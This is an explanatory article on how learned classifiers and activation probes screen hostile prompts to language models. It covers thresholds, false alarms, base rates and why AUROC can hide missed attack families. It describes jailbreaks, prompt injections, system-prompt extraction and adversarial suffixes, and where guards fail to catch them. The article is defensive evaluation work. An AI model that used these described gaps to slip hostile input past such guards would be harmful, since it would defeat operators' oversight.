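# How far learned classifiers can be relied on to screen hostile inputs to language models

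## What an input classifier is and how it is built

An input classifier is a trained model that reads text on its way to a large language model and scores how hostile it is. Software compares the score with a fixed cut-off, then lets the text through or blocks it. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use these classifiers, often called "guards" or "guardrails", because the main model's own training to refuse bad requests usually works but sometimes fails. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, describes that training as a tendency rather than a guarantee, and cites simple attacks that got past the refusals of a dozen leading models every time. A spam filter does much the same job for email, and it too sometimes blocks legitimate messages.

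A trained classifier is hard to trust because nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so nobody can look up how it will classify a new text. How much this matters depends on what the classifier has to detect and how its developers built it.

### The kinds of hostile input

Hostile input is text meant to make a language model produce harmful content or act against its user or operator. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts it into four families: harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and extraction attacks.

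The plainest kind of hostile input is a harmful request, in which someone asks outright for something the model should refuse, such as how to forge a doctor's note. A jailbreak asks for the same thing in a form meant to get around the refusal, such as a scene in a play where one character explains to another how to forge the note. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by that purpose, as a direct attack by the user on the restrictions placed on a model's output.

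Prompt injection aims to change the model's task. An application usually sends the main model its own instructions joined to some data to work on. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, write this as p||d, prompt followed by data. In their example, the prompt asks for a summary and the data is the Declaration of Independence, but someone has added a line at the end asking for the word "Injected", and the model prints it. Apart from the occasional delimiter, nothing in the joined string marks where the instructions stop and the data begins. The example is an indirect injection because the planted line arrived inside material the model was reading, and the user may well be its victim. In a direct injection, users type the countermanding instruction themselves, for instance by telling the summarising bot to forget the summary and write a limerick.

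Extraction attacks try to reveal what the operator has hidden. Most applications begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user does not see. A customer who gets a bank's assistant to recite its system prompt has carried out an extraction attack. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, published a new list for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection came first for the third year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that there are few recorded incidents. Hidden context exposure has its own entry, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

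Sources draw the boundaries between these families differently. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the page for an early classifier, gives a sample "jailbreak" that tells a model to drop its instructions and reveal its system prompt, which NIST calls prompt extraction. Jacob and colleagues count any query without an injection as benign, even one that is toxic or breaks the provider's rules, so by their definition their detector is correct when it passes a jailbreak. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted as hostile.

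### Where the classifier sits

*Exstill* describes a guard that checks both the prompts sent to the main model and the replies returned to the user. The input classifier is the part that checks prompts. In Jacob and colleagues' design, it forwards harmless queries unaltered and blocks the rest with a refusal. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) instead treat a flag from the classifier as a triage signal, after which the surrounding application may block, refuse or rewrite. They also note that keeping the guard separate lets an operator change what it blocks without retraining the main model.

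An email or web page that an agent fetches reaches the main model without the user typing it, so the operator has to route it through the classifier as well. Oblakov and colleagues exclude from their guard's scope any planted instruction that the guard is never shown. However good a classifier is, it can fail to protect the main model if the surrounding system doesn't send it all the outside text.

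Who runs the detector also matters. A developer can use one to screen a single application's traffic, which is fairly regular, while a model provider has to screen everyone's traffic, including ordinary chat. Jacob and colleagues argue that chat contains almost no injections, because people seldom attack themselves, so nearly every alarm an injection detector raises on it is false.

### One prompt, from text to decision

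The page for Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small current classifier, gives "Hello, world!" as a test input. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. Layers of arithmetic then mix these lists, so that each token's numbers come to depend on the tokens around it. The last step produces two raw scores, one for "benign" and one for "malicious".

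Turning two raw scores into one usable number takes a standard formula. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard from the French company Mistral AI, spells it out for a model that answers a yes/no question about the text, such as whether it promotes violence:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

Here z_yes and z_no are the raw scores for the two answers. Dividing top and bottom by exp(z_yes) gives s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_yes − z_no))). This is the sigmoid function, σ, of the gap between the raw scores, so s depends only on that gap. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of about −6.9 gives 0.001, which is the score Meta prints for "Hello, world!". Meta's other sample, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and has a blank where the unsafe request would go, scores 1.000.

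A threshold then determines which texts pass. Shieldstral uses 0.5, so a text that scores 0.001 passes and one that scores 1.000 does not. The formula does not ensure that nine in ten texts scoring 0.9 are hostile.

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning each one. A long email therefore gets several scores, and the operator needs a rule for combining them.

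### Counting the errors

Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 inputs, 100 of them hostile, with these results (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of hostile inputs that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. Each rate uses only its own row. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither is much use without the other. For example, a classifier that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

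AUROC is meant to measure a classifier's performance without depending on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hostile input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If three hostile texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three harmless ones score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the hostile text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs. The exception is the pair 0.3 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

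Dividing all six scores by ten leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier no longer flags anything. Something similar happens in practice. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 test inputs and got an AUROC of 0.757, which is mediocre but well above chance. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 93% of the attacks. The test was hard and lopsided, since most of the attacks were indirect injections from a single collection, but the result still shows that AUROC is a poor guide to how well a classifier decides at a given threshold.

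### Fine-tuned text classifiers

Developers usually build an input classifier by taking a language model already trained on general text and training it further on examples labelled hostile or harmless. For each example, the model produces a score p, and the training program computes a penalty, which is −log p if the label is hostile and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. A hostile text scored at 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, and the same text scored at 0.1 gets 2.30. The program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers inside it, to lower the penalty, and repeats this across all the examples.

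Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million weights, while its Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a general model, Llama 4 Scout, whose layers each hold one shared block of weights and sixteen specialist blocks. Meta removed the specialist blocks, kept the shared block and trained the remaining model to classify. Llama Guard 4 still works by generating text: it writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, lists the categories violated, according to OpenRouter's *Meta: Llama Guard 4 12B*.

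These models receive only the text that the operator passes to them, which can be a problem. Fomin found that neither Prompt Guard 2 nor Llama Guard can represent the descriptions of an AI agent's tools, so neither could be included in a test on attacks hidden in tool results.

Input classifiers are quick. Lan and colleagues measured about 44 milliseconds per text for the larger Prompt Guard 2. Oblakov and colleagues timed fifteen guards with between half a billion and 15 billion weights and got medians from 14 to 243 milliseconds. Size was a poor guide to speed, as one guard with a billion weights took 20 milliseconds and another with 0.6 billion took 37. Their own guard took 14 milliseconds under one software configuration and 33 under another, so timings from different papers are hardly comparable.

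### A general model told to judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model used as a classifier without further training. The operator gives it an instruction and the text to screen, and asks for a verdict. A strong model's extensive knowledge helps with this task. In the test by Lan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used as a judge, had the highest AUROC of the four systems compared, 0.897.

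It also took 3.9 seconds per text on average, including network delays, nearly ninety times as long as Prompt Guard 2. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, estimates that screening all traffic with a model about as capable as the main one could double the cost of the service.

It is less clear how much the wording of the instruction matters. Fomin tried four wordings with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as the judge. Depending on the wording, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, but the wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternative prompts with Google's Gemini models and saw no significant improvement over their first prompt. Stronger models may be less sensitive to phrasing, or the first prompt may already have been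 good. The two papers test different models on different attacks, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Linear activation probes

The third design reads the main model instead of the text. While a language model processes a prompt it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those, and the simplest version is a single line:

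p = σ(w·h + b)

The list h holds the activations at one point in the model. Fomin uses the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message, which gives 4,096 numbers. The list w holds one learned weight for each activation. The dot product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a learned number added to that total.

For an example with three activations instead of 4,096, let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −1) and b = −0.5. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, adding b gives 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags this input. Together, w and b define a flat boundary through the space of activations, with the flagged inputs on one side. Training uses the same penalty as before but adjusts only w and b, leaves the main model unchanged, and takes minutes.

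Running a probe takes little extra computation, because the main model has to compute its activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a judge built on a language model, and they report comparable accuracy for their best probes. Those probes are more elaborate than the one-line version and differ mainly in how they pool scores over long texts. Google now runs probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini.

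A probe can use whatever the main model has computed about its input, including tool descriptions. However, it needs access to the model's activations, which someone who rents a closed model over the internet doesn't have. Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside the closed one and probing that instead. A probe also works only with the model it was fitted on, since the same position in another model's activations represents something else.

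Fomin compared all of these on the same collection of about 105,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of inputs flagged, with the probe at a threshold of 0.9:

| Type of input | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7 | 97.4 | 85.8 | 64.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5 | 28.9 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| Indirect injections | 37.3 | 27.4 | 7.1 | 53.1 |
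| Attacks on agents through tools | – | – | 21.5 | 91.5 |
| Extraction | 100.0 | 15.2 | 31.8 | 68.7 |
| Harmless inputs (false positives) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

No method does best in every row. Llama Guard is excellent on plain harmful requests, which Meta trained it to detect, but it catches fewer than a third of the jailbreaks. Prompt Guard 2 looks weak in most rows, but it also raised by far the fewest false alarms. Lowering its threshold would presumably catch more hostile inputs and raise more false alarms. The judge is a small model, much weaker than the GPT-5.5 used in the other study. Fomin built the probe, but tested it only on datasets withheld from its training, which is a stricter test than most authors use. The probe's impressive figure for attacks on agents depends heavily on which main model it reads.

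### Where the labels come from

Every trained classifier, including a probe, learns what counts as hostile from labelled examples. The most expensive way to get these examples is to ask experts. Cybersecurity specialists picked and labelled short attack requests for Google DeepMind's probes. They also picked and labelled "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks, such as one asking how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. Without hard negatives, a classifier can do well in training by flagging anything that mentions hacking.

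Labeling texts by their source takes much less work than judging them one by one. Of the collections that Fomin assembled, six contain only hostile prompts and five only harmless ones, including a large archive of office emails from Enron. The risk is that a model can lower its penalty by learning what Enron emails look like rather than what makes a prompt hostile.

Examples of injections are easy to generate. Jacob and colleagues take an ordinary task with its data and insert a second task into the data using one of several published templates. The label is correct because they inserted the injection themselves. They also include attacks that people wrote in the wild, since templates alone would give too little variety.

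*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method that starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, and the forbidden side includes acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes many queries for each entry, and each query is labelled according to the side of the list it came from. The team translates and paraphrases the queries, or applies known jailbreaking techniques to them, so that the same idea appears in many forms. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and add harmless queries from contractors to reduce false alarms. Finally, they fine-tune a language model on all of this data. When the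 rules change, they can generate a new training set without commissioning months of labelling.

The drawback is that people read few of the examples, so a query that doesn't match the rule it was based on keeps the wrong label. For Shieldstral, Mistral has a language model check the labels in public datasets and deletes every example where the model disagrees. This surely removes many mistakes, but it must also remove some correctly labelled examples that the model got wrong, presumably the subtle ones.

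Shieldstral's training set also includes examples meant to teach fine distinctions. A language model takes a safe text and two neighbouring categories of harm, and rewrites the text to fit the first category but not the second. The rewritten text enters the training set twice, once with a question about the first category and the answer "yes", and once with a question about the second and the answer "no". Oblakov and colleagues similarly pair prompts by topic, matching harmful ones about drugs with harmless ones about pharmacology.

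Training sets have grown much larger. *TRACE* (2026), a paper that tests safety models, lists 13,997 training examples for the first Llama Guard in 2023, about half a million for an NVIDIA guard in 2025 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. Shieldstral used about 54 million, although a text paired with several questions is counted once for each question.

### Which guards are current

Meta's developer site still listed Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 in August 2026, and Lan and colleagues chose Prompt Guard 2 as their specialised classifier in October. But newer open models have overtaken Llama Guard. Oblakov and colleagues ran 35 open guards through one set of tests and published a closer comparison of the eleven best and four others in wide use. Among these fifteen, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B came first, SingGuard-2B second and Llama Guard 4 fourteenth. The exact order is somewhat suspect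 because the researchers' own guard finished third and they wrote some of the tests themselves, in Russian. But Llama Guard 4 also scored lowest of the fifteen at classifying prompts from Aegis-2.0, an English collection that they did not help write.

The Qwen3Guard models and Shieldstral are also in current use. Qwen (2025), the model team at Alibaba, released Qwen3Guard to screen both prompts and replies. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* announced Shieldstral on August 4, 2026, and argued that no fixed list of harms suits everyone, because a text can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. Operators of Shieldstral therefore write their policy as a question at the time of use. Research results on Prompt Guard and Llama Guard cover models that many people have installed, but they probably understate what the best open guards can do.

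### Why the weights do not settle the matter

A keyword filter is easy to audit because anyone can open its list of forbidden phrases and see what it will stop. A learned classifier is harder to audit because its rule is spread across all the weights that training adjusted to reduce the penalties. The larger Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million of these weights and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion, and no particular weight stands for "block requests for the system prompt".

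A classifier's weights determine the score it gives any text, but computing that score shows only how it treats that one text. Testing every possible text is infeasible, because even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, a 512-token window allows 10^1536 different texts. Knowing in advance how a classifier treats a whole class of inputs would require a description of its rule much shorter than the weights themselves, and nobody has one for these models.

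A linear probe is also hard to interpret, even though it has only 4,097 learned numbers and a formula that fits on one line. Anyone can read the weight on, for example, the 2,017th activation, but that activation has no clear meaning. Fomin explains that single neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers have tried to get round this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a longer list of cleaner features. The probe also depends on the 8 billion weights of the model that produced the activations.

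Sharma and colleagues point out that anyone can learn the intended behaviour of their classifiers from the constitution, which is a real advantage over unexplained labels. But the classifiers are trained on examples generated from the constitution, so they may follow its rules closely or loosely. The result of training also depends on chance. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs 100 times on the same data from different random starting values, and the copies' errors differed enough that the team had to use a separate set of examples to choose among them. The chosen copy was often clearly not the one that did best in the final test.

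So trust in a classifier has to rest on evidence from outside its weights, and there are four sources of it. In tests, researchers run labelled inputs through the classifier, or have people try to defeat it, and count what gets past. In explanation work, they try to identify the signals in a text that produce the classifier's score. Mathematical proofs show that no change of a certain kind, such as swapping a limited number of words, can flip a given decision. In case studies, researchers examine one failure at a time to work out what went wrong.

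## Thresholds, false alarms and rare attacks

Operators usually set a classifier's threshold using harmless inputs. They decide what share of these they are willing to block, then find the score that only that share exceeds. This is convenient because it needs no examples of attacks. Harmless prompts are easy to collect, and no one knows what future attacks will look like.

### Setting the threshold

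Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

Here C is a set of harmless calibration prompts, s(x) is the score of prompt x, and α is the false-positive budget, the share of harmless inputs the operator is willing to flag. Q₁₋α is the (1−α) quantile, the value at or below which a share 1−α of the scores fall. The classifier flags every input that scores above τ.

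With 200 calibration prompts and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 190th score from the lowest, so ten prompts score above it. With a limit of 1%, only two prompts score above the threshold, and one odd prompt in the set can shift it a long way. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 1,000 prompts to leave even one above the threshold, and many more to place the threshold accurately.

Keeping false alarms low can require a threshold very close to 1. Jacob and colleagues found that Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 2.9% of the harmless inputs in their test at the default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.999 only reduced this to 1.8%, and reaching about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988.

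Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, used another common rule, choosing the threshold with the best F1, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right. They trained the same detector five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five copies performed about equally well, presumably because few inputs scored between the extremes. Still, a threshold is specific to one trained copy, so an operator who retrains a classifier should set the threshold again.

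Adjusting the threshold helps only with inputs that score close to it. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran three released detectors on several collections of attacks, and the attacks they missed had average scores of about 0.01 or less. A threshold low enough to catch those attacks would also flag many harmless inputs. Lan and colleagues did something similar with their GPT-5.5 judge, setting its threshold at 0.0527 to miss as few attacks as possible. On the calibration data, it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs.

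False alarms can be just as hard to remove. Shire and Kim collected harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and one of their detectors scored 32% of them at 0.9 or higher. They also rescaled the scores to be closer to true probabilities. This did not change the false alarms, because the rescaling keeps every score in the same order and on the same side of 0.5.

### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, a classifier with a false-positive rate of only 0.1% can still raise more false alarms than true ones. If a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them hostile, a classifier with that false-positive rate and a detection rate of 65.3% would catch about 65 attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless prompts. The traffic figures are invented, but Jacob and colleagues measured both rates for PromptShield, their own injection detector.

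- True flags: 100 × 0.653 ≈ 65
- False flags: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of flags that are right: 65 / 1,065 ≈ 6%

Statisticians call this last figure precision. The detector makes few mistakes per harmless prompt, but there are 9,999 harmless prompts for every hostile one, so the mistakes swamp the successes. If π is the share of inputs that are hostile, then, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it,

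precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The next table applies the formula to PromptShield and to Prompt Guard, which detected 9.4% of the attacks at the same false-positive rate.

| Share of inputs that are hostile | PromptShield: flags that are right | Prompt Guard: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98.6% | 91.3% |
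| 1 in 100 | 86.8% | 48.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39.5% | 8.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1% | 0.9% |

Only the traffic differs between rows. PromptShield would have to cut its false-positive rate to about 0.0065%, or one harmless prompt in 15,000, while keeping its detection rate, for half of its flags in the bottom row to be right.

How much a precision of 6% matters depends on what happens to flagged prompts. If an analyst has to read each one, fifteen false alarms for every real attack will soon exhaust them. If the service simply refuses flagged prompts, it turns away 1,000 harmless prompts in a million and stops 65 attacks out of 100, which some operators would accept. Few would accept turning away 2.9% of harmless prompts, the share Prompt Guard flagged at its default threshold, and Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would.

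Nobody has a good figure for how rare attacks are in real traffic, and the rate surely varies between services. Shire and Kim treat 999 harmless inputs to one injection as realistic. At that ratio, their best detector has a precision of 7.0%, compared with 89.3% when one input in ten is an injection. The same detector had a nearly perfect F1 score, above 0.98, on ordinary test data.

Test sets seldom resemble traffic in which attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked AI agents in the records of their tool calls. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. One of their own detectors had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every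 true one. These detectors read finished sessions rather than incoming prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

The same experiment shows that a detector's false-positive rate depends partly on which harmless inputs are in the test. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions built to look suspicious. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% with the ordinary sessions and 3.9% with the suspicious-looking ones.

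### What detectors catch on a small budget

Jacob and colleagues made PromptShield by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 20,000 examples. They tested it and several earlier detectors on about 24,000 inputs from other collections. The table gives the percentage of injections detected at four false-positive rates.

| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
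| PromptShield, 8 billion weights | 0.998 | 94.8 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| PromptShield, 184 million weights | 0.976 | 43.2 | 40.5 | 31.5 | 0.0 |
| Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even the best detector catches only half as many injections when the allowed false-alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.05%. Prompt Guard has a clearly better AUROC than InjecGuard but catches fewer injections at 1%. The smaller PromptShield's detection rate is zero at 0.05% because no threshold below the maximum score brought its false alarms down that far.

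Larger models and more training data both improved detection. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the large version detected 28.1% of attacks when trained on 1,000 examples instead of 20,000. A model with 61 million weights, trained on the full set, detected 3.1%.

The 65.3% figure is probably too high. Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, which an operator could not do, and they write that they should have used separate data. At most 24 harmless prompts in the test can lie above a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate, so the threshold's position is rather uncertain. The test also favoured PromptShield, because some of its training injections and some of the test injections came from the same four templates, though with different linking phrases. Meta had reported 71% detection for Prompt Guard at a 1% false-alarm rate on its own test, compared with 12.8% here, a gap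 that reflects the choice of test as much as the detector.

Newer detectors still miss most hard attacks when false positives are kept low. At a false-positive rate of 1% on the hard collection that Lan and colleagues used in October 2026, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 1.2% of attacks and GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%. Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained to give probabilities for decisions, did best of the four systems, catching 12.5% despite a lower AUROC than GPT-5.5.

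### When the calibration prompts are too tidy

The quantile rule guarantees the budget only on traffic like the calibration prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues tested how badly this can go wrong with five detectors. Four of them read the inside of the main model:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.
- GradSafe compares gradients, the changes to the model's weights that training on a prompt would call for.
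- HiddenDetect looks in the activations for signs associated with refusal.
- A linear probe, the one-line kind, learns from the same 1,600 reference prompts as MTK.

The fifth, windowed perplexity, uses only the text and measures how improbable stretches of it are under a language model. The researchers tested all five with four open chat models, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

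Thresholds were first set for a 5% false-positive budget on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, it was 11.6% with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. On WildChat, a second collection of real traffic, 19 of the 20 detector-model pairings exceeded the 5% budget.

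False-alarm rates probably exceeded the 5% target mainly because the Dolly prompts used for calibration are cleaner than what people actually type. Dolly prompts get lower scores, which pulls the threshold down, so ordinary messy prompts land above it. MTK and the probe also had Dolly prompts among their harmless references, which can only have lowered Dolly's scores further. Chance accounts for some of the overshoot, since a 5% threshold set on only 200 prompts can easily produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher than that. The small sample doesn't explain the rest, because MTK had fewer false alarms when its threshold was set on equally small samples of ToxicChat.

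Calibrating the threshold on real traffic reduces false alarms, but it also reduces detection. MTK's false alarm rate on Llama-2 fell to 5.4%, while its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The linear probe's detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5%. Much of the earlier detection had depended on a threshold that flagged about a fifth of real users' harmless prompts.

Training a classifier on the kind of text it will screen can keep its false-alarm rate closer to the target. Jacob and colleagues set thresholds for a 0.05% false-alarm rate on prompts from applications, then tested them on ordinary chat. A version of PromptShield trained without chat flagged 0.32% of it, more than six times the target, while the standard version, whose training data included chat, flagged 0.06%.

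Tehabsim and colleagues then tightened the budget to 1%, still calibrating on real traffic. These are the results with Llama-3, averaged over the twelve families:

| Detector | AUROC | Detected at a 5% budget | Detected at a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
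| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The probe's average of 41.6% is the highest that any of the four internal detectors reached with any of the four models. MTK has the highest AUROC in the study, 0.962, but at a 1% budget it did barely better than windowed perplexity, whose AUROC is not far above chance.

These are research detectors on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, all several generations old, and two of the detectors are partly the researchers' own adaptations. Google's probes for Gemini are much more elaborate than the one here. So 41.6% is a poor estimate of what a well-funded production system would catch. But the attackers in this study were easy opponents, since they reused published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors.

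### How AUROC hides a missed family

An average detection rate over twelve attack families can hide one that mostly goes undetected. The clearest case is SAA, which adds a machine-generated string to the end of a request. With Llama-2 and a false-positive rate of 5.4%, MTK detected 11.4% of SAA prompts. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it detected all of them. The harmless test set had 500 prompts, so the higher rate meant wrongly flagging 38 of them instead of 27.

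MTK's AUROC for this family is 0.942, and the two operating points nearly determine that number. At a false-positive rate of 7.6%, every SAA prompt is above the threshold and so outscores at least 92.4% of the harmless prompts, which means the AUROC is at least 0.924. At 5.4%, MTK misses 88.6% of SAA prompts, and these outscore at most 94.6% of the harmless ones. Even if the rest outscore every harmless prompt, the AUROC is at most 0.886 × 0.946 + 0.114 × 1, or about 0.952. Most of the attacks therefore score in a narrow band just below the top few per cent of harmless prompts, and an operator whose threshold lies above that band will miss them despite the high AUROC.

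The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold falls. False-positive rates between 0 and 1% take up a hundredth of the plot's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A detector that catches no attacks until its false-positive rate reaches 5%, and all of them after that, has an AUROC of 0.95.

A slightly larger false-alarm budget would have solved the problem in the SAA case, but with Llama-3, MTK caught only 0.2% of the family at a 5% budget, despite an AUROC of 0.918. Of the 16 pairings of internal detector and model, 11 had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate under 20%, and nine still did with SAA excluded. Separate experiments in the same study show that the choice of reference prompts also affects which families get through.

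Windowed perplexity is the crudest of the detectors and weak on average, but with three of the four models it caught every SAA prompt, the kind the other detectors missed most, even at a 1% false-positive budget. This is probably because the added strings look nothing like normal text. The averages do not show this strength. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate for each attack family at a stated false-positive rate, with the AUROC as a supplement.

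### What a clean test shows

Sometimes a classifier catches every attack in a test. Suppose that it would miss a share p of all attacks of the kind tested. The chance that it catches n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that could still plausibly produce a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true miss rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would include at least one miss, so a test with no misses rules out those rates with 95% confidence. Showing that a classifier misses no more than 0.1% of attacks therefore takes about 3,000 attacks with no misses. One miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/n.

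Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for samples of more than 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. One example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a test finds no failures in 520 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%.

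Kaur also calculates how much a test with no failures should change a tester's mind. A test of 520 prompts is good evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. Suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it drops only to about 44%.

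The rule also applies to false alarms. PromptShield would need a false-positive rate of 0.0065% for half its flags to be right when one prompt in 10,000 is hostile. Showing that a classifier's rate is below that level takes about 46,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. A busy service receives that many quickly, although someone still has to check that they are harmless. Tens of thousands of realistic and varied attacks are much harder to collect.

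The test attacks need to be varied because the derivation multiplies the chances for separate trials, which is valid only if the trials are independent. The 500 SAA prompts released with MTK all contain the same request and differ mainly in the string at the end. A detector that catches one will probably catch most of the others, so 500 catches in a row would be much weaker evidence than the figure of 3/500 implies. Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement set with 850 different requests before drawing conclusions about the SAA family.

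The bound also assumes that the test inputs and future inputs are drawn at random from the same pool. If they aren't, running more trials doesn't fix the problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a paper on AI-agent guardrails that work by text similarity, reports a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 harmless calibration examples for either of two models. By the rule, the false-positive rate should be below 1.6%. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, with different request templates and source formats, the rate was 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other.

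Miss rates vary at least as much. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the 0.99 quantile of its scores on one collection of harmless prompts, then kept it fixed while varying the attacks. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

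## Performance on kinds of data absent from training

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The two parts contain different texts from the same sources, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the source. Mosscap, for example, is a dataset of attempts to get a password out of a chatbot. In the version that Fomin assembled, every prompt is hostile and comes with the same system prompt about guarding the password. A classifier that flags anything containing that system prompt will score perfectly on unseen Mosscap prompts, but it won't detect attacks on chatbots with other system prompts.

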